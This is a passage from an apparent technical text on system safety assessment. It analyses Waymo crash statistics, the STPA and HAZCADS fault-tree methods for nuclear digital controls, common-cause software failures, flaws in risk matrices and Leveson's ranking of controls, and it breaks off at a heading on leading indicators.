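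Even the longer record, of 271 million miles, is too short to show reliably whether a fleet has half as many fatal crashes as human drivers. Human drivers would have about six over that distance, and a fleet that was twice as safe would have about three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one.

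Waymo's record includes so few deaths that one doubtful case can change the result, while one more or less among the 183 injury crashes would hardly matter. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Whether his death belongs in Waymo's record depends on the counting rule.

The ratio of deaths to minor crashes is not fixed, so analysts cannot reliably estimate deaths from the number of minor crashes. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo has had about 60, although three serious crashes are too few to establish that figure. An estimate of serious crashes based on the human ratio would have been too high for Waymo and would be too low for a system with a rare but deadly flaw.

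### What a software update does to the evidence

All these figures combine many versions of Waymo's software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. Applied strictly, their argument would restart the mileage count with each update. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new version separately before release.

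Miles driven on earlier software should still count for something, because most of the software may be unchanged. How much they should count depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are, which cannot be made from the crash record. The cars in a fleet also share their software, so a fault can affect many of them at once, and their miles are therefore not the independent trials that the rule of three assumes.

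Crash data from a new version of Waymo's software can quickly show that it is still safer than human drivers, but detecting that it is worse than the previous version takes longer. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, and Waymo would have about seven at its past rate. If the new version's rate were 50% higher, it would have about ten, but the old version would also have ten or more by chance in about one of every seven stretches of that length.

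Crash records can miss a dangerous fault. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. A year later the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave. Waymo reported no collisions, so the incidents do not appear in its crash rate. In STPA, failing to stop for a school bus is an unsafe control action, which analysts can list before any collision happens.

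### Testing other measures against accidents

If the quality of a system's controls is a good measure of its safety, systems with better scores should have fewer losses, and accident records could test this prediction. Suppose the scores divide a group of systems into two halves with equal exposure, and the true loss rate in the better-scoring half is half that in the other. An analyst would need about 70 losses in total for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The rates for chemical plants below are invented for illustration.

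| Loss | Rate in the better half | Rate in the worse half | Exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes with injuries | 0.67 per million miles | 1.34 per million miles | 70 million miles |
| Fatal robotaxi crashes | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 4.2 billion miles |
| Major accidents at 500 chemical plants | 1 per 20,000 years per plant | 1 per 10,000 years per plant | 1,900 years |

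Robotaxis have driven enough miles to measure their injury rates, but comparable systems with different hazard-analysis scores are hard to find. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare crash rates between companies. They could compare Waymo's cities, but a city with weaker controls might also have more dangerous streets.

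The same kind of test could work for other widely used systems that often cause minor losses, and perhaps for AI agents that developers can run through thousands of trials. Major accidents at nuclear or chemical plants, or with a new type of spacecraft, are too rare for the test to work in time. Operators of these systems can use counts of more frequent events, such as near-accidents or failures of a control, as leading indicators, but they would then have to assume that those events have the same causes as the disasters. A score that predicted robotaxi injuries would not remove the need for that assumption, because the causes of a chemical plant explosion may have little in common with those of everyday collisions.

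## Putting unsafe control actions into fault trees

Nuclear plants have too few accidents for engineers to judge from the records whether a new control system is safe, so engineers rely on models such as fault trees. These models work well for pumps and valves, which have long service records. Many plants are now replacing analogue controls with digital ones, which have shorter records and can cause a loss without breaking.

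*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) gives the example of a controller that shuts down a reactor whenever the pressure passes a set limit. Operators expect the pressure to pass that limit during start-up and consider it acceptable, but the controller shuts the reactor down anyway. A fault tree that contains only component failures has no event for this. Analysts using STPA could find it, because it is a command given in the wrong context. Their list of unsafe control actions would not show whether the command could cause a loss by itself or whether something else would also have to go wrong, but a fault tree that included the command would.

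Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) therefore combined the two methods in Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS). Their first concern was cyberattacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every plant to have a plan for protecting its digital systems but, according to Williams and Clark, does not explain how to develop one.

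### From control structure to fault tree

HAZCADS has six steps:

1. Analysts collect the plant's design documents and what is known about its hazards.
2. They draw the control structure. This puts the pipes, valves and digital network in one diagram, whereas plants usually map the network separately.
3. They identify the unsafe control actions.
4. They build an ordinary fault tree of hardware failures, which they can do in parallel with the second and third steps.
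5. They add the unsafe control actions to the tree, next to the hardware failures that have the same effect.
6. They solve the tree for its minimal cut sets and sort these by what they contain.

Only the fifth step is new. Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, demonstrate it on a small test rig that pumps water through a cooling tank. The tank drains if the valve is open while the pump is off. In the ordinary tree, only hardware faults can leave the valve open. The extended tree adds the possibility that a controller sends "open" when the valve should stay closed, or fails to send "close" when it should shut. It also includes separate events for each device that relays the command, such as the operator's workstation and a network switch. The tree grew from 7 events to 30.

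Analysts enter these commands as "undeveloped" events, recording what could happen without working out why. HAZCADS leaves out STPA's fourth step, the search for causes. Williams and Clark correctly argue that analysts need to know only an event's effect to place it in the tree, but two events that look separate may have the same cause, and the tree will not show it.

In 18 of the test rig's 176 minimal cut sets, for example, all the unsafe commands come from one device, either the workstation or the network switch. A single faulty or hacked switch could cause both the event at the valve and the event at the pump, even though the tree shows them separately and they look like two layers of protection.

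### The feedwater example

The main demonstration of HAZCADS uses a fictional feedwater system with a layout typical of commercial nuclear plants. The system supplies water to two steam generators so that they can carry heat away from the reactor. Either generator can remove enough heat on its own, so the loss occurs only if both stop working.

An ordinary fault tree gave 36 minimal cut sets. The extended tree gave 256:

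| Contents of the cut set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only hardware failures | 36 | 14% |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Only unsafe control actions | 100 | 39% |

The 36 hardware combinations are the same ones that the ordinary tree produced. It had missed the other 220.

The sevenfold increase is less dramatic than it looks because the totals count pairs of causes. If each steam generator can stop working because of any of 6 hardware failures or 10 unsafe control actions, pairing a cause in one generator with a cause in the other gives 36 hardware combinations (6 × 6), 120 mixed ones (2 × 6 × 10) and 100 digital ones (10 × 10). These match the published figures. One more unsafe control action for each generator would raise the total from 256 to 289.

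The number of cut sets is therefore a poor guide to how likely the loss is. Unsafe control actions appear in 86 per cent of the cut sets, but they would not necessarily cause 86 per cent of the losses. If each unsafe control action were a thousand times less likely than each hardware failure, the 36 hardware cut sets would account for more than 99 per cent of the risk.

The structure of the results is more useful. Eight of the system's 18 digital components do not appear in any cut set, so a security team with limited time can concentrate on the other ten. This applies only to the loss being analyzed. On the test rig, the fan controller has no part in draining the tank, but it could matter a great deal if the hazard were overheating. The shorter list also depends on the analysts having found all the unsafe control actions.

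This version of HAZCADS assigned no probabilities. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, because an attacker who needs two things to go wrong will try to cause both, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading. It is a bigger limitation for accidental faults, where a plant's owners want to know which of the 256 combinations are likely enough to worry about.

### Later versions

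*HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) describes the version that EPRI published in 2018. It is still qualitative, but analysts now also measure each event's importance. They treat an unsafe control action first as certain and then as impossible, and see how much this changes the loss. The result helps them set a target for how effective the safeguards on each digital component must be. Other EPRI methods deal with the causes.

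Some HAZCADS fault trees do contain numbers. For the test rig, Williams and Clark gave every unsafe control action a probability of 1 as a label, not an estimate, so that the software could pick out the combinations that contained unsafe control actions.

Clark and Williams report that analysts have used HAZCADS on real plant systems with known problems and have always found the root cause, along with many other possible failures. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if the analysts had not known about the problems beforehand and if someone had checked how many of the other failures were realistic.

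HAZCADS also focuses on commands and makes faults in the feedback hard to trace. *Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adds "unsafe information flows", meaning readings that are missing, unneeded, mistimed or wrong, to the fault tree. In the paper's example, a converter turns a sensor's voltage into a digital pressure reading. If the converter reports a normal value when the pressure is high, the controller will not turn on the spray that lowers it. Without this addition, analysts have no obvious way to include safety systems that only display information.

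### Shared faults in redundant systems

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory has gone further and assigned probabilities. Its researchers first had to deal with redundancy. A control structure often shows a controller as one box even if the plant has eight copies of it, and analysts may not consider the copies until they look for causes. By then they may have overlooked faults that disable all the copies at once.

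*Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) draws the control structure in layers so that every copy is visible. Wherever several copies could give the same unsafe command, it adds another event to the fault tree for all of them doing so at once.

They tried this on a digital reactor trip system, which shuts down a reactor by dropping control rods into its core. The system has four divisions, each with its own processors. Some processors compare sensor readings with safe limits, and others count the votes and pass on the command to shut down. Despite this redundancy, the analysis found 13 single events, all shared failures, that could disable the main protection system. Five were in hardware and eight in software. The software events came from four types of component, each of which could fail to send the command or send it too late.

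The plant also has a separate automatic protection system and manual controls in two rooms. When Bao and colleagues included these, preventing a shutdown took a combination of at least four events. They found this without using probabilities, and it is a strong argument for backups that work differently from the main system.

### Where the probabilities come from

Bao and colleagues then estimated the probability of one of the eight software events, in which all the processors that check the sensor readings fail to send the command. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The network starts with mistakes people might make while specifying and writing the software, and ends with the software event, which came from STPA.

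The calculation has five parts:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The software contains a fault | 0.00943 | Estimates of human error, combined in the network |
| Software with a fault fails when needed | 0.0198 | Calibrated to operating records |
| The software fails when needed | 0.000187 | Product of the two values above |
| Share of failures that affect every copy | 0.05 | Chosen from published values |
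| Every copy fails together | 0.0000093 | Product of the two values above |

The second value, 0.0198, is the probability that software with a fault will fail when needed. Safety software in nuclear plants had responded to 4,457 demands without a failure. Bao and colleagues combined this record with an initial assumption about how reliable such software is, and got an average failure probability of 0.000204. Dividing this by 0.0103, the network's probability that typical safety software contains a fault, gives 0.0198.

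As a result, the network has little influence on the estimate. The estimate comes from the operating record, which gives 0.000204 for typical software, and the network lowers this by 8 per cent to 0.000187. If all the fault probabilities were ten times as high, the calibrated value would be a tenth as large and the estimate would stay the same. The network can still adjust the estimate for software developed more or less carefully than usual.

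By the rule of three, that record of 4,457 demands without a failure is compatible with a failure probability as high as 0.00067, more than three times the estimate. The demands were also on other systems, so the estimate assumes that the new software is similar to them. Boeing made the same kind of assumption when it used the record of industrial batteries to assess the 787.

The result is also an average over programs that might have been written. On these figures, the software has a 99 per cent chance of having no fault and never failing in this way, and a 1 per cent chance of having a fault and failing about once in 50 demands. The average of about one failure in 5,000 demands can still be useful for planning, although no actual plant would have software that fails at that rate.

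### How often identical programs fail together

The most questionable value is the 5 per cent share of failures that affect every copy. Bao and colleagues list published values from 0.1 to 30 per cent, depending on the equipment and the quality of the engineering. Across that range, the probability that all the copies fail together could be from 0.0000002 to 0.000056, a 300-fold difference.

Even the top of the range may be too low for software. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, whereas two pumps of the same model usually wear out at different times. If both copies receive the same inputs, one will fail whenever the other does, so the share would be 100 per cent and the probability of a joint failure would be 0.000187, 20 times the estimate. In practice, each division has its own sensors, so the inputs may differ slightly, and a fault that depends on an exact value or moment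 might affect only one copy.

Suppose two copies share a fault but different conditions trigger it in each. Using the figures in the table, the probability that both fail is roughly 0.00943 × 0.0198², or 0.0000037, which is still about a hundred times higher than if the copies were completely independent. For a pair of processors, the share therefore lies between 2 and 100 per cent, depending on how alike their inputs are.

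In *Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2021) replaced the single chosen value with a scoring system. Analysts grade eight defences against shared failures, such as physical separation, testing and safety culture. Each grade earns points, and the share is the total divided by 50,000. This gave 4.5 per cent for all eight processors that check the sensor readings, and 12.4 per cent for the two in the same division.

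The scores make the judgement easier to review, but the designers of the scoring system chose the points to keep results within the range of published values. An assessed system with the worst grade in every category would get 30 per cent. Analysts therefore cannot use the scores to express the possibility that identical programs nearly always fail together, even though Bao and colleagues assumed that every division ran the same software.

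### Results for a reactor protection system

Bao and colleagues replaced an older analogue trip system with the new fault tree in a model of a typical pressurised water reactor. The estimated probability that the reactor fails to shut down when needed fell from 4.3 to 1.3 in a million. Mechanical failure of the control rods to drop accounted for 95 per cent of the remaining probability. The researchers conclude that shared software failures do not significantly affect the system's reliability.

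The estimated probability that a shared software fault disables all the processors that check the sensors is 8.5 in a million, almost seven times the total for the whole system. It has so little effect on the total only because the separate protection system and the operators would also have to fail. The conclusion therefore depends more on these backups being independent of the software than on the software's quality.

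Their figures can be used to test this. The combinations they list imply that operators fail to shut down the reactor manually about once in 100 attempts. Suppose the copies of the software always fail together, and the cause also disables the separate protection system, perhaps because both follow the same mistaken specification. The operators would be the only protection left, and this combination would have a probability of 0.000187 × 0.01, or 1.9 in a million. The total would rise from 1.3 to 3.1 in a million, and most of the improvement over the analogue system would disappear.

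The model's estimates of how often the reactor core would be damaged also fell, by 46 per cent for general disturbances, 20 per cent for medium-sized coolant leaks and 3 per cent for small ones. Some of this drop comes from the comparison itself. The old trip system had two channels and the new one has four divisions, so the new system had more redundancy as well as digital parts. For the system that starts emergency cooling, the researchers replaced the old model's single cautious figure with a detailed fault tree.

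Bao, Shorthill and colleagues caution in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (2022) that their results demonstrate a method using very limited design information and test data, and do not evaluate real systems. They add that nuclear engineers have no agreed way to model software reliability.

Bao and colleagues also present a second method, for software with plenty of test results, and try it on a pressure sensor for drones. The sensor's developers had run 10,951 tests and reported eight defects. Bao and colleagues treated each test as one hour, which gives about 7 failures per 10,000 hours. If they had treated each test as one minute, the rate would have been 60 times higher. The tests also deliberately covered unusual combinations of inputs, so even a correct conversion to hours would not give the sensor's failure rate in normal use.

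### One unsafe command and two pumps

The chemical reactor from the discussion of risk assessment shows how much such uncertain values can matter. Its backup cooling has two pumps and fails 61 times in a million demands, mostly from causes the pumps share. Suppose one controller starts both pumps. If it fails to give the "start" command after normal cooling stops, neither pump runs. This unsafe control action is a minimal cut set by itself, so analysts add its probability to the total.

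The table gives results for values of that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The last two columns show the effect of two possible improvements. The owners could buy pumps of different designs, which removes the causes they share, or install a simple separate switch that starts the pumps if the controller does not. The switch fails one time in 100.

| Probability of the unsafe command | Failures of backup cooling per million demands | Share due to the command | Failures with different pumps | Failures with a separate switch |
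|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 62 | 2% | 12 | 61 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 71 | 14% | 21 | 61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 161 | 62% | 111 | 62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,061 | 94% | 1,011 | 71 |

The command adds little to the risk at the low end of the range but accounts for almost all of it at the high end, where the careful estimates for the pumps and the valve make no practical difference. The estimated frequency of explosions rises 17-fold, from once in 1.6 million years to once in 94,000 years, entirely because of the value with the least evidence.

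The ranking of the two improvements changes too. Different pumps are better if the probability of the unsafe command is below about 50 in a million, and the switch is better if it is above that. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 60,000 demands without a failure to show that the probability is below 50 in a million. The 4,457 demands in the Idaho study would be too few to determine which improvement is better.

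### What bounds and rankings can still do

The owners can still make a sensible choice without knowing the probability. With the switch, backup cooling fails between 61 and 71 times in a million across the whole range. With different pumps, it could fail more than 1,000 times in a million. If the owners mainly want to avoid a bad outcome, they should choose the switch. If they can afford both, using both reduces failures to between 11 and 21 in a million, and the uncertainty about the command matters much less.

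The NRC's policy in 2022 followed similar reasoning. If a shared digital fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or an equivalent one. As Bao and colleagues point out, this extra equipment costs money, makes the plant more complex and can introduce new errors. In the pump example, the switch achieves almost nothing if the probability of the unsafe command is one in a million. NRC staff were drafting a policy that would let plants use risk assessments to justify other measures, which would make the missing probability important again.

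Another approach is to assume the worst and calculate how much protection the plant needs. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, proposed such guidance in 2021. Analysts use STPA to find the unsafe control actions, then assume that a shared software fault makes the entire digital system fail with probability 1. The resulting increase in the frequency of core damage determines how far the plant must reduce the risk. Engineers then develop the loss scenarios and eliminate or mitigate them.

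For the chemical reactor, giving the unsafe command a probability of 1 would mean an explosion about once a century. If the owners would accept one explosion in a million years, that probability could be at most 39 in a million. This figure is a requirement and does not depend on a guess about the software's reliability. Bao and colleagues object that the approach is too conservative and may understate how much safer digital controls make a plant. Their criticism is fair when the worst case is used to estimate risk, but less so when it is used to set a target.

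Showing that the plant meets the target is harder. Testing would take about 77,000 demands without a failure, and any change to the software could mean starting again. Engineers would therefore have to judge whether the safeguards they add are strong enough, and for that they would again need some measure of how well a control works.

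## Rating risk by the strength of controls

Engineers can describe how a control works even when they cannot estimate how often it will fail. Removing a danger from the design usually protects people better than an alarm does, and an alarm usually protects them better than instructions in a training manual. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) proposes using this order to rate risk, in order to improve the risk matrix, a table that many organisations already use to decide which dangers to tackle first.

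### The standard risk matrix

A risk matrix has severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Its users place each danger in a cell, and the cell gives the level of risk. This is the version in the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
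| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defines these words loosely. "Catastrophic" includes any death and any damage of $10 million or more, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills 300. "Probable" means expected to happen several times in the life of an item, and "improbable" means so unlikely that people may assume it won't happen. Another level, "eliminated", is for dangers that can no longer occur.

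Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 specialists in and around the US Defense Department for *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised. Some liked the risk matrix because senior managers could see the biggest risks at a glance. But interviewees also described people who filled it in only to meet a requirement, or who moved a risk to a lower-risk cell to avoid angering a superior.

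A risk matrix can give wrong answers even when people use it honestly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this result with a matrix of only four cells. Severity and frequency are each low or high. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and "high" starts at 0.5. The true risk is frequency times severity, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity:

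| Severity | Frequency | True risk | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a lower true risk than every hazard rated low. A manager who used the ratings to decide whether to fix a medium hazard or a low one would always choose the wrong one, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

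Severe hazards are often rarer because people try hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested for Cox's reversal in 12 infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada, where this pattern was strong. The matrix put the real risks in the right order, and the reversal appeared only when they added invented cases that followed the same trend. The matrix's main fault in this data was that it hid large differences, since its "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold.

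Matrices can also be hard to read. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, reports that members of the public got only 11 of 18 comparisons right, even with a version redesigned to help them. Leveson knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a similar lack of objective checks where forecasters use matrices to issue warnings.

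### Rating hazards instead of failures

Leveson's first change is to replace component failures with hazards in the matrix. This makes severity easier to judge, because the stakeholders have already ranked the losses and the analysts have linked each hazard to them. It also accounts for causes that involve no failure.

Leveson supports this change with two cases in which researchers applied STPA to a real military system and compared the result with the official assessment. These are the developers' own cases, and Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal.

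In one case, the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk army helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which makes it a medium risk in the table above. The assessors relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. But duplicates share any design error, and rigorous development doesn't supply a missing requirement. Leveson reports that STPA found realistic and relatively likely ways that all the failures dismissed as improbable could happen. The same matrix would rate the loss of flight information as a high risk if it were "occasional".

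The official assessment also missed combinations of conditions. A crew may cope without a heading or an altitude reading on a clear day, but not without both in fog. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down Black Hawks after communication broke down between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft. The STPA included this set of conditions, but the official assessment did not. That is a serious omission in the official assessment, but the STPA's inclusion of the conditions is weaker evidence of foresight, because its analysts worked about two decades after the accident and could have known about it.

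The other case was a naval vessel with a software-based positioning system. The vessel entered service on the basis of the official assessment, and those responsible ignored the STPA. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage. Leveson writes cautiously that the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios in the STPA. However, an analysis that lists many scenarios has many chances to match an accident. The evidence would be stronger with a count of similar vessels whose STPA scenarios never happened.

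Both cases are about which causes an assessment includes, so neither tests Leveson's second change, replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls available for each cause.

### Four ranks of control

Leveson suggests four ranks, with 1 as the strongest. The examples here apply them to the battery fumes that could stop a train's fire detector from working:

| Rank | What the control does | Example |
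|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminates the cause through design, with high assurance | Use batteries that give off no fumes |
| 2 | Reduces or controls the cause through design | Ventilate the battery compartment |
| 3 | Detects the cause and limits its effects | Warn the driver when fumes build up |
| 4 | Relies only on training and procedures | Tell staff to look for fires themselves |

The order resembles one that safety engineers have long used to choose between controls. It is attractive as a measure because it applies equally to hardware, software and people. In one of Leveson's examples, a helicopter pilot does not press the pedals far enough to counter the turning force of the main rotor. This may happen because an instrument has failed, because the instruments work but show too little information, or because the pilot misunderstands how the aircraft will respond. Engineers might find a failure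 rate for the instrument but not for the other two causes. But they can rank the controls for all three, even before the detailed design exists.

Leveson concedes that four ranks may be too simple and suggests also grading how well a control works within its rank. For the chemical reactor with two identical backup pumps, adding a third identical pump and switching to pumps of different designs are both rank 2 controls. But the third pump would hardly help, while pumps of different designs would prevent most failures of the backup cooling.

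The ranks also describe *potential* controls, so a cause that engineers could design out gets rank 1 even if no one ever funds the change. This is reasonable when a team is comparing early concepts, but it would make a finished system look safer than it is.

### Earlier scoring schemes

Leveson had already used similar ratings on two NASA projects. One involved new software tools for air traffic controllers. Air traffic control was already very safe, so the aim was to avoid making it less safe. The team rated each proposed feature by how much it might reduce safety margins, weaken controllers' awareness of the traffic, or erode the skills they would need to take over from the software. The team also asked whether a feature could make existing safeguards ineffective. Most ratings were low, medium or high, and the team converted them to weighted numbers and combined them.

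Analysts who use the existing system as a baseline do not have to say how safe air traffic control is overall. But the total depends on the weights, which Leveson describes only as reflecting the relative importance of the criteria.

The other project compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed missions to the Moon and Mars. Since there was little history to go on, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues replaced likelihood with "mitigation potential", meaning how easily engineers could eliminate or control a hazard. For a nuclear reactor overheating on a planet's surface, the option of not using nuclear power got a high rating because it removes the hazard, and its cost was medium. A backup power supply got the lowest rating because it would only limit the damage, and its cost was high. A program then combined such ratings with severity into an "overall residual safety-risk metric" for each design.

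Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, work through a version of this metric for three ways of launching small satellites. For each hazard and each type of loss, they rate severity (*S*) as 1, 4, 9 or 16. They rate the available control (*M*) from 1, for complete elimination, to 4, where engineers can only reduce the losses. The total is

Σ *w* × (*S* + *M*),

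where the weight *w* is 10 for harm to people, 5 for loss of the mission, and 1 for each of three kinds of financial or property loss. A lower total is better. The last two columns below are recalculated from their ratings:

| Concept | Published total | Recalculated total | Total from severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use rocket, launched from the ground | 1,241 | 1,214 | 1,014 |
| Reusable rocket, launched from the ground | 1,231 | 1,231 | 1,028 |
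| Single-use rocket, launched from an aircraft | 1,532 | 1,532 | 1,299 |

The published total for the single-use ground rocket appears to have two digits swapped, and correcting it moves that rocket from second place to first. The 17-point gap between the top two comes entirely from ratings of possible damage to launch facilities.

A bigger problem is that the control ratings, which were supposed to replace likelihood, do not affect the order. Severity alone gives the same ranking because it can contribute as many as 16 points and the control rating at most 4. A deadly hazard that engineers have completely eliminated should add nothing to the total, but it scores 16 + 1 = 17. A hazard that could cause severe injury, and that they can neither prevent nor control, scores only 9 + 4 = 13.

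Rising and Leveson also value the exercise because disagreements over ratings expose hidden assumptions, a benefit that doesn't depend on the total. For example, engineers may disagree about how much they can learn from inspecting a rocket after it returns.

### The STPA-informed matrix

Gregorian and Yoo keep the layout of the military matrix but replace likelihood with a score for controls. Reducing a cause through design earns 3 points, detecting it and responding earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Each type of control counts only once, so the maximum is 6. To comply with the military standard, they convert the score to the standard's likelihood terms: 0 is "frequent", 1 is "probable", 2 or 3 is "occasional", 4 or 5 is "remote", and 6 is "improbable". Causes that the controls eliminate go in a separate row.

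They tried this on a hypothetical military helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot on board. An STPA of the link between the operator and the aircraft's software produced 67 loss scenarios. Adopting every recommended control would eliminate 30 of them.

Gregorian and Yoo chose point values in equal steps because they are easy to use. A design change alone earns 3 points, the same as an alarm plus training. They mention 1, 5 and 15 as an alternative, which would give the design change 15 points and the alarm and training together only 6. They say that finding out how effective each type of control is would take a separate thesis.

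Their treatment of severity has a clearer flaw. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls and loses control of the helicopter. Gregorian and Yoo propose three safeguards and estimate how severe the outcome would be with each one alone:

| Safeguard | Points | Remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about developing problems | 2 | Negligible |
| An emergency system that acts if the pilot does not | 2 | Marginal |
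| Training | 1 | Critical |

The warnings and the emergency system are the same type of control, so the score is 2 + 1 = 3, or "occasional". The average severity is "marginal", which makes the risk medium. If the designers removed two of the helicopter's three safeguards and kept only the warnings, the score would fall to 2, which is still "occasional", but the severity would become "negligible" and the risk rating would improve from medium to low.

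The result also depends on how analysts group the causes. When Gregorian and Yoo combined the 67 scenarios into 39 narrower versions of the original hazards, none of the 39 scored below 3, although two of the individual scenarios did. They warn that people could manipulate the scores and recommend having different people rate the controls and the severity. They could not compare their matrix with another method because the helicopter was hypothetical.

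### Two designs with the same average

Suppose three things could keep a train's doors shut in a fire: fumes that disable the detector, a burnt-out motor, and a jammed door. Design A uses batteries that don't emit fumes and doors that spring open without a motor, but relies on trained staff to force a jammed door. Its ranks are 1, 1 and 4. Design B ventilates the batteries, shields the motor and has door tracks that jam less often, so its ranks are 2, 2 and 2. Both designs average 2, but design A relies on training alone to control one cause.

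Invented numbers can show what the average hides. Assume that rank 1 controls always work, rank 2 controls work 99 times in 100, and training works 9 times in 10. The last two columns give how often the doors would stay shut in a fire:

| Design | Average rank | Weakest rank | If each cause arises once in 10 years | If jams arise only once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
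| B | 2 | 2 | Once in 333 years | Once in about 500 years |

Design B is more than three times as safe if jams are as common as the other causes, but design A is about 20 times as safe if jams are rare. Averaging the ranks is a poor choice in either case because they are ordinal. Judging each design by its weakest rank would draw attention to the jammed door, but it would favour design B whether or not jams are rare. To choose correctly, the railway has to know roughly how often doors jam, which is the kind of likelihood the ranks were meant to replace.

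A list of every cause's rank is more useful than any single figure calculated from the ranks. The railway could use the list to find the cause that depends on training, then ask how common it is and whether a better control exists.

### Whether a better rank means fewer losses

Leveson acknowledges that the proposal assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, but argues that the alternatives are worse. Engineers otherwise apply old hardware failure rates to new systems, and either leave out software and people or invent probabilities for them. Leveson also considers the assumption better than trusting rigorous software development to remove the risk.

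This is a good argument for including the ranks in an assessment, but a weaker one for replacing likelihood altogether, because engineers can use failure rates for pumps and ranks for causes that have no such rates. Leveson accepts that engineers can calculate the effect of duplicating hardware, but they lack a way to put both kinds of result on one scale.

The assumption is also more plausible when comparing controls for the same cause than when comparing different causes. Replacing an instruction with a physical lock will usually make the same accident rarer. But a cause with a rank 2 control doesn't necessarily lead to fewer losses than a different cause with a rank 3 control. Rank describes the type of control, and a well-designed alarm may work better than a badly designed barrier. The Mars lander's software had a rank 3 control that checked for stuck sensors before using their readings,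 but this check did not stop the false signal.

To test the assumption, researchers could have analysts rank the controls before a system enters service and then count how often each cause leads to a hazard. A single system has dozens of causes, so this would give far more comparisons than waiting for whole systems to have accidents. But a simple count could mislead, because engineers tend to give the most dangerous causes the strongest controls, and those causes might still produce the most incidents even if the controls help.

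A fairer test would follow the same cause before and after its control changes. An airline could fit an automatic safeguard to half its fleet, chosen at random, and leave the other half with the existing procedure. Accidents would be too rare to show a difference, so the airline would have to count minor incidents as well. Many trials like this, with different types of control, could show how much protection each rank typically adds and how much that varies.

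Even a well-tested rating would apply only while the controls stayed as strong as when the analysts rated them. Leveson points out that maintenance errors, changes in training and weaker management oversight alter the risk once a system is in use. The refrigeration at the Bhopal plant was a design control, but it offered no protection after the staff switched it off.

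## Monitoring assumptions while the system operates

Managers need to notice a weakening control before it leads to an accident. The petrochemical industry has spent decades looking for a few warning signs that work at every site, such as overdue maintenance, small leaks and equipment failure rates. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) suggests that the lack of progress may mean no such general signs exist. Some common measures also track the wrong kind of accident. The investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland warned that companies that concentrate on injuries to individual workers may feel safer than they are.

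Leveson instead proposes deriving the warning signs from the assumptions behind each system's controls. In this method, a **leading indicator** is a sign that an assumption on which safety depends is weakening or has failed. The method borrows from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army's long-term planning.

### From a control to an indicator

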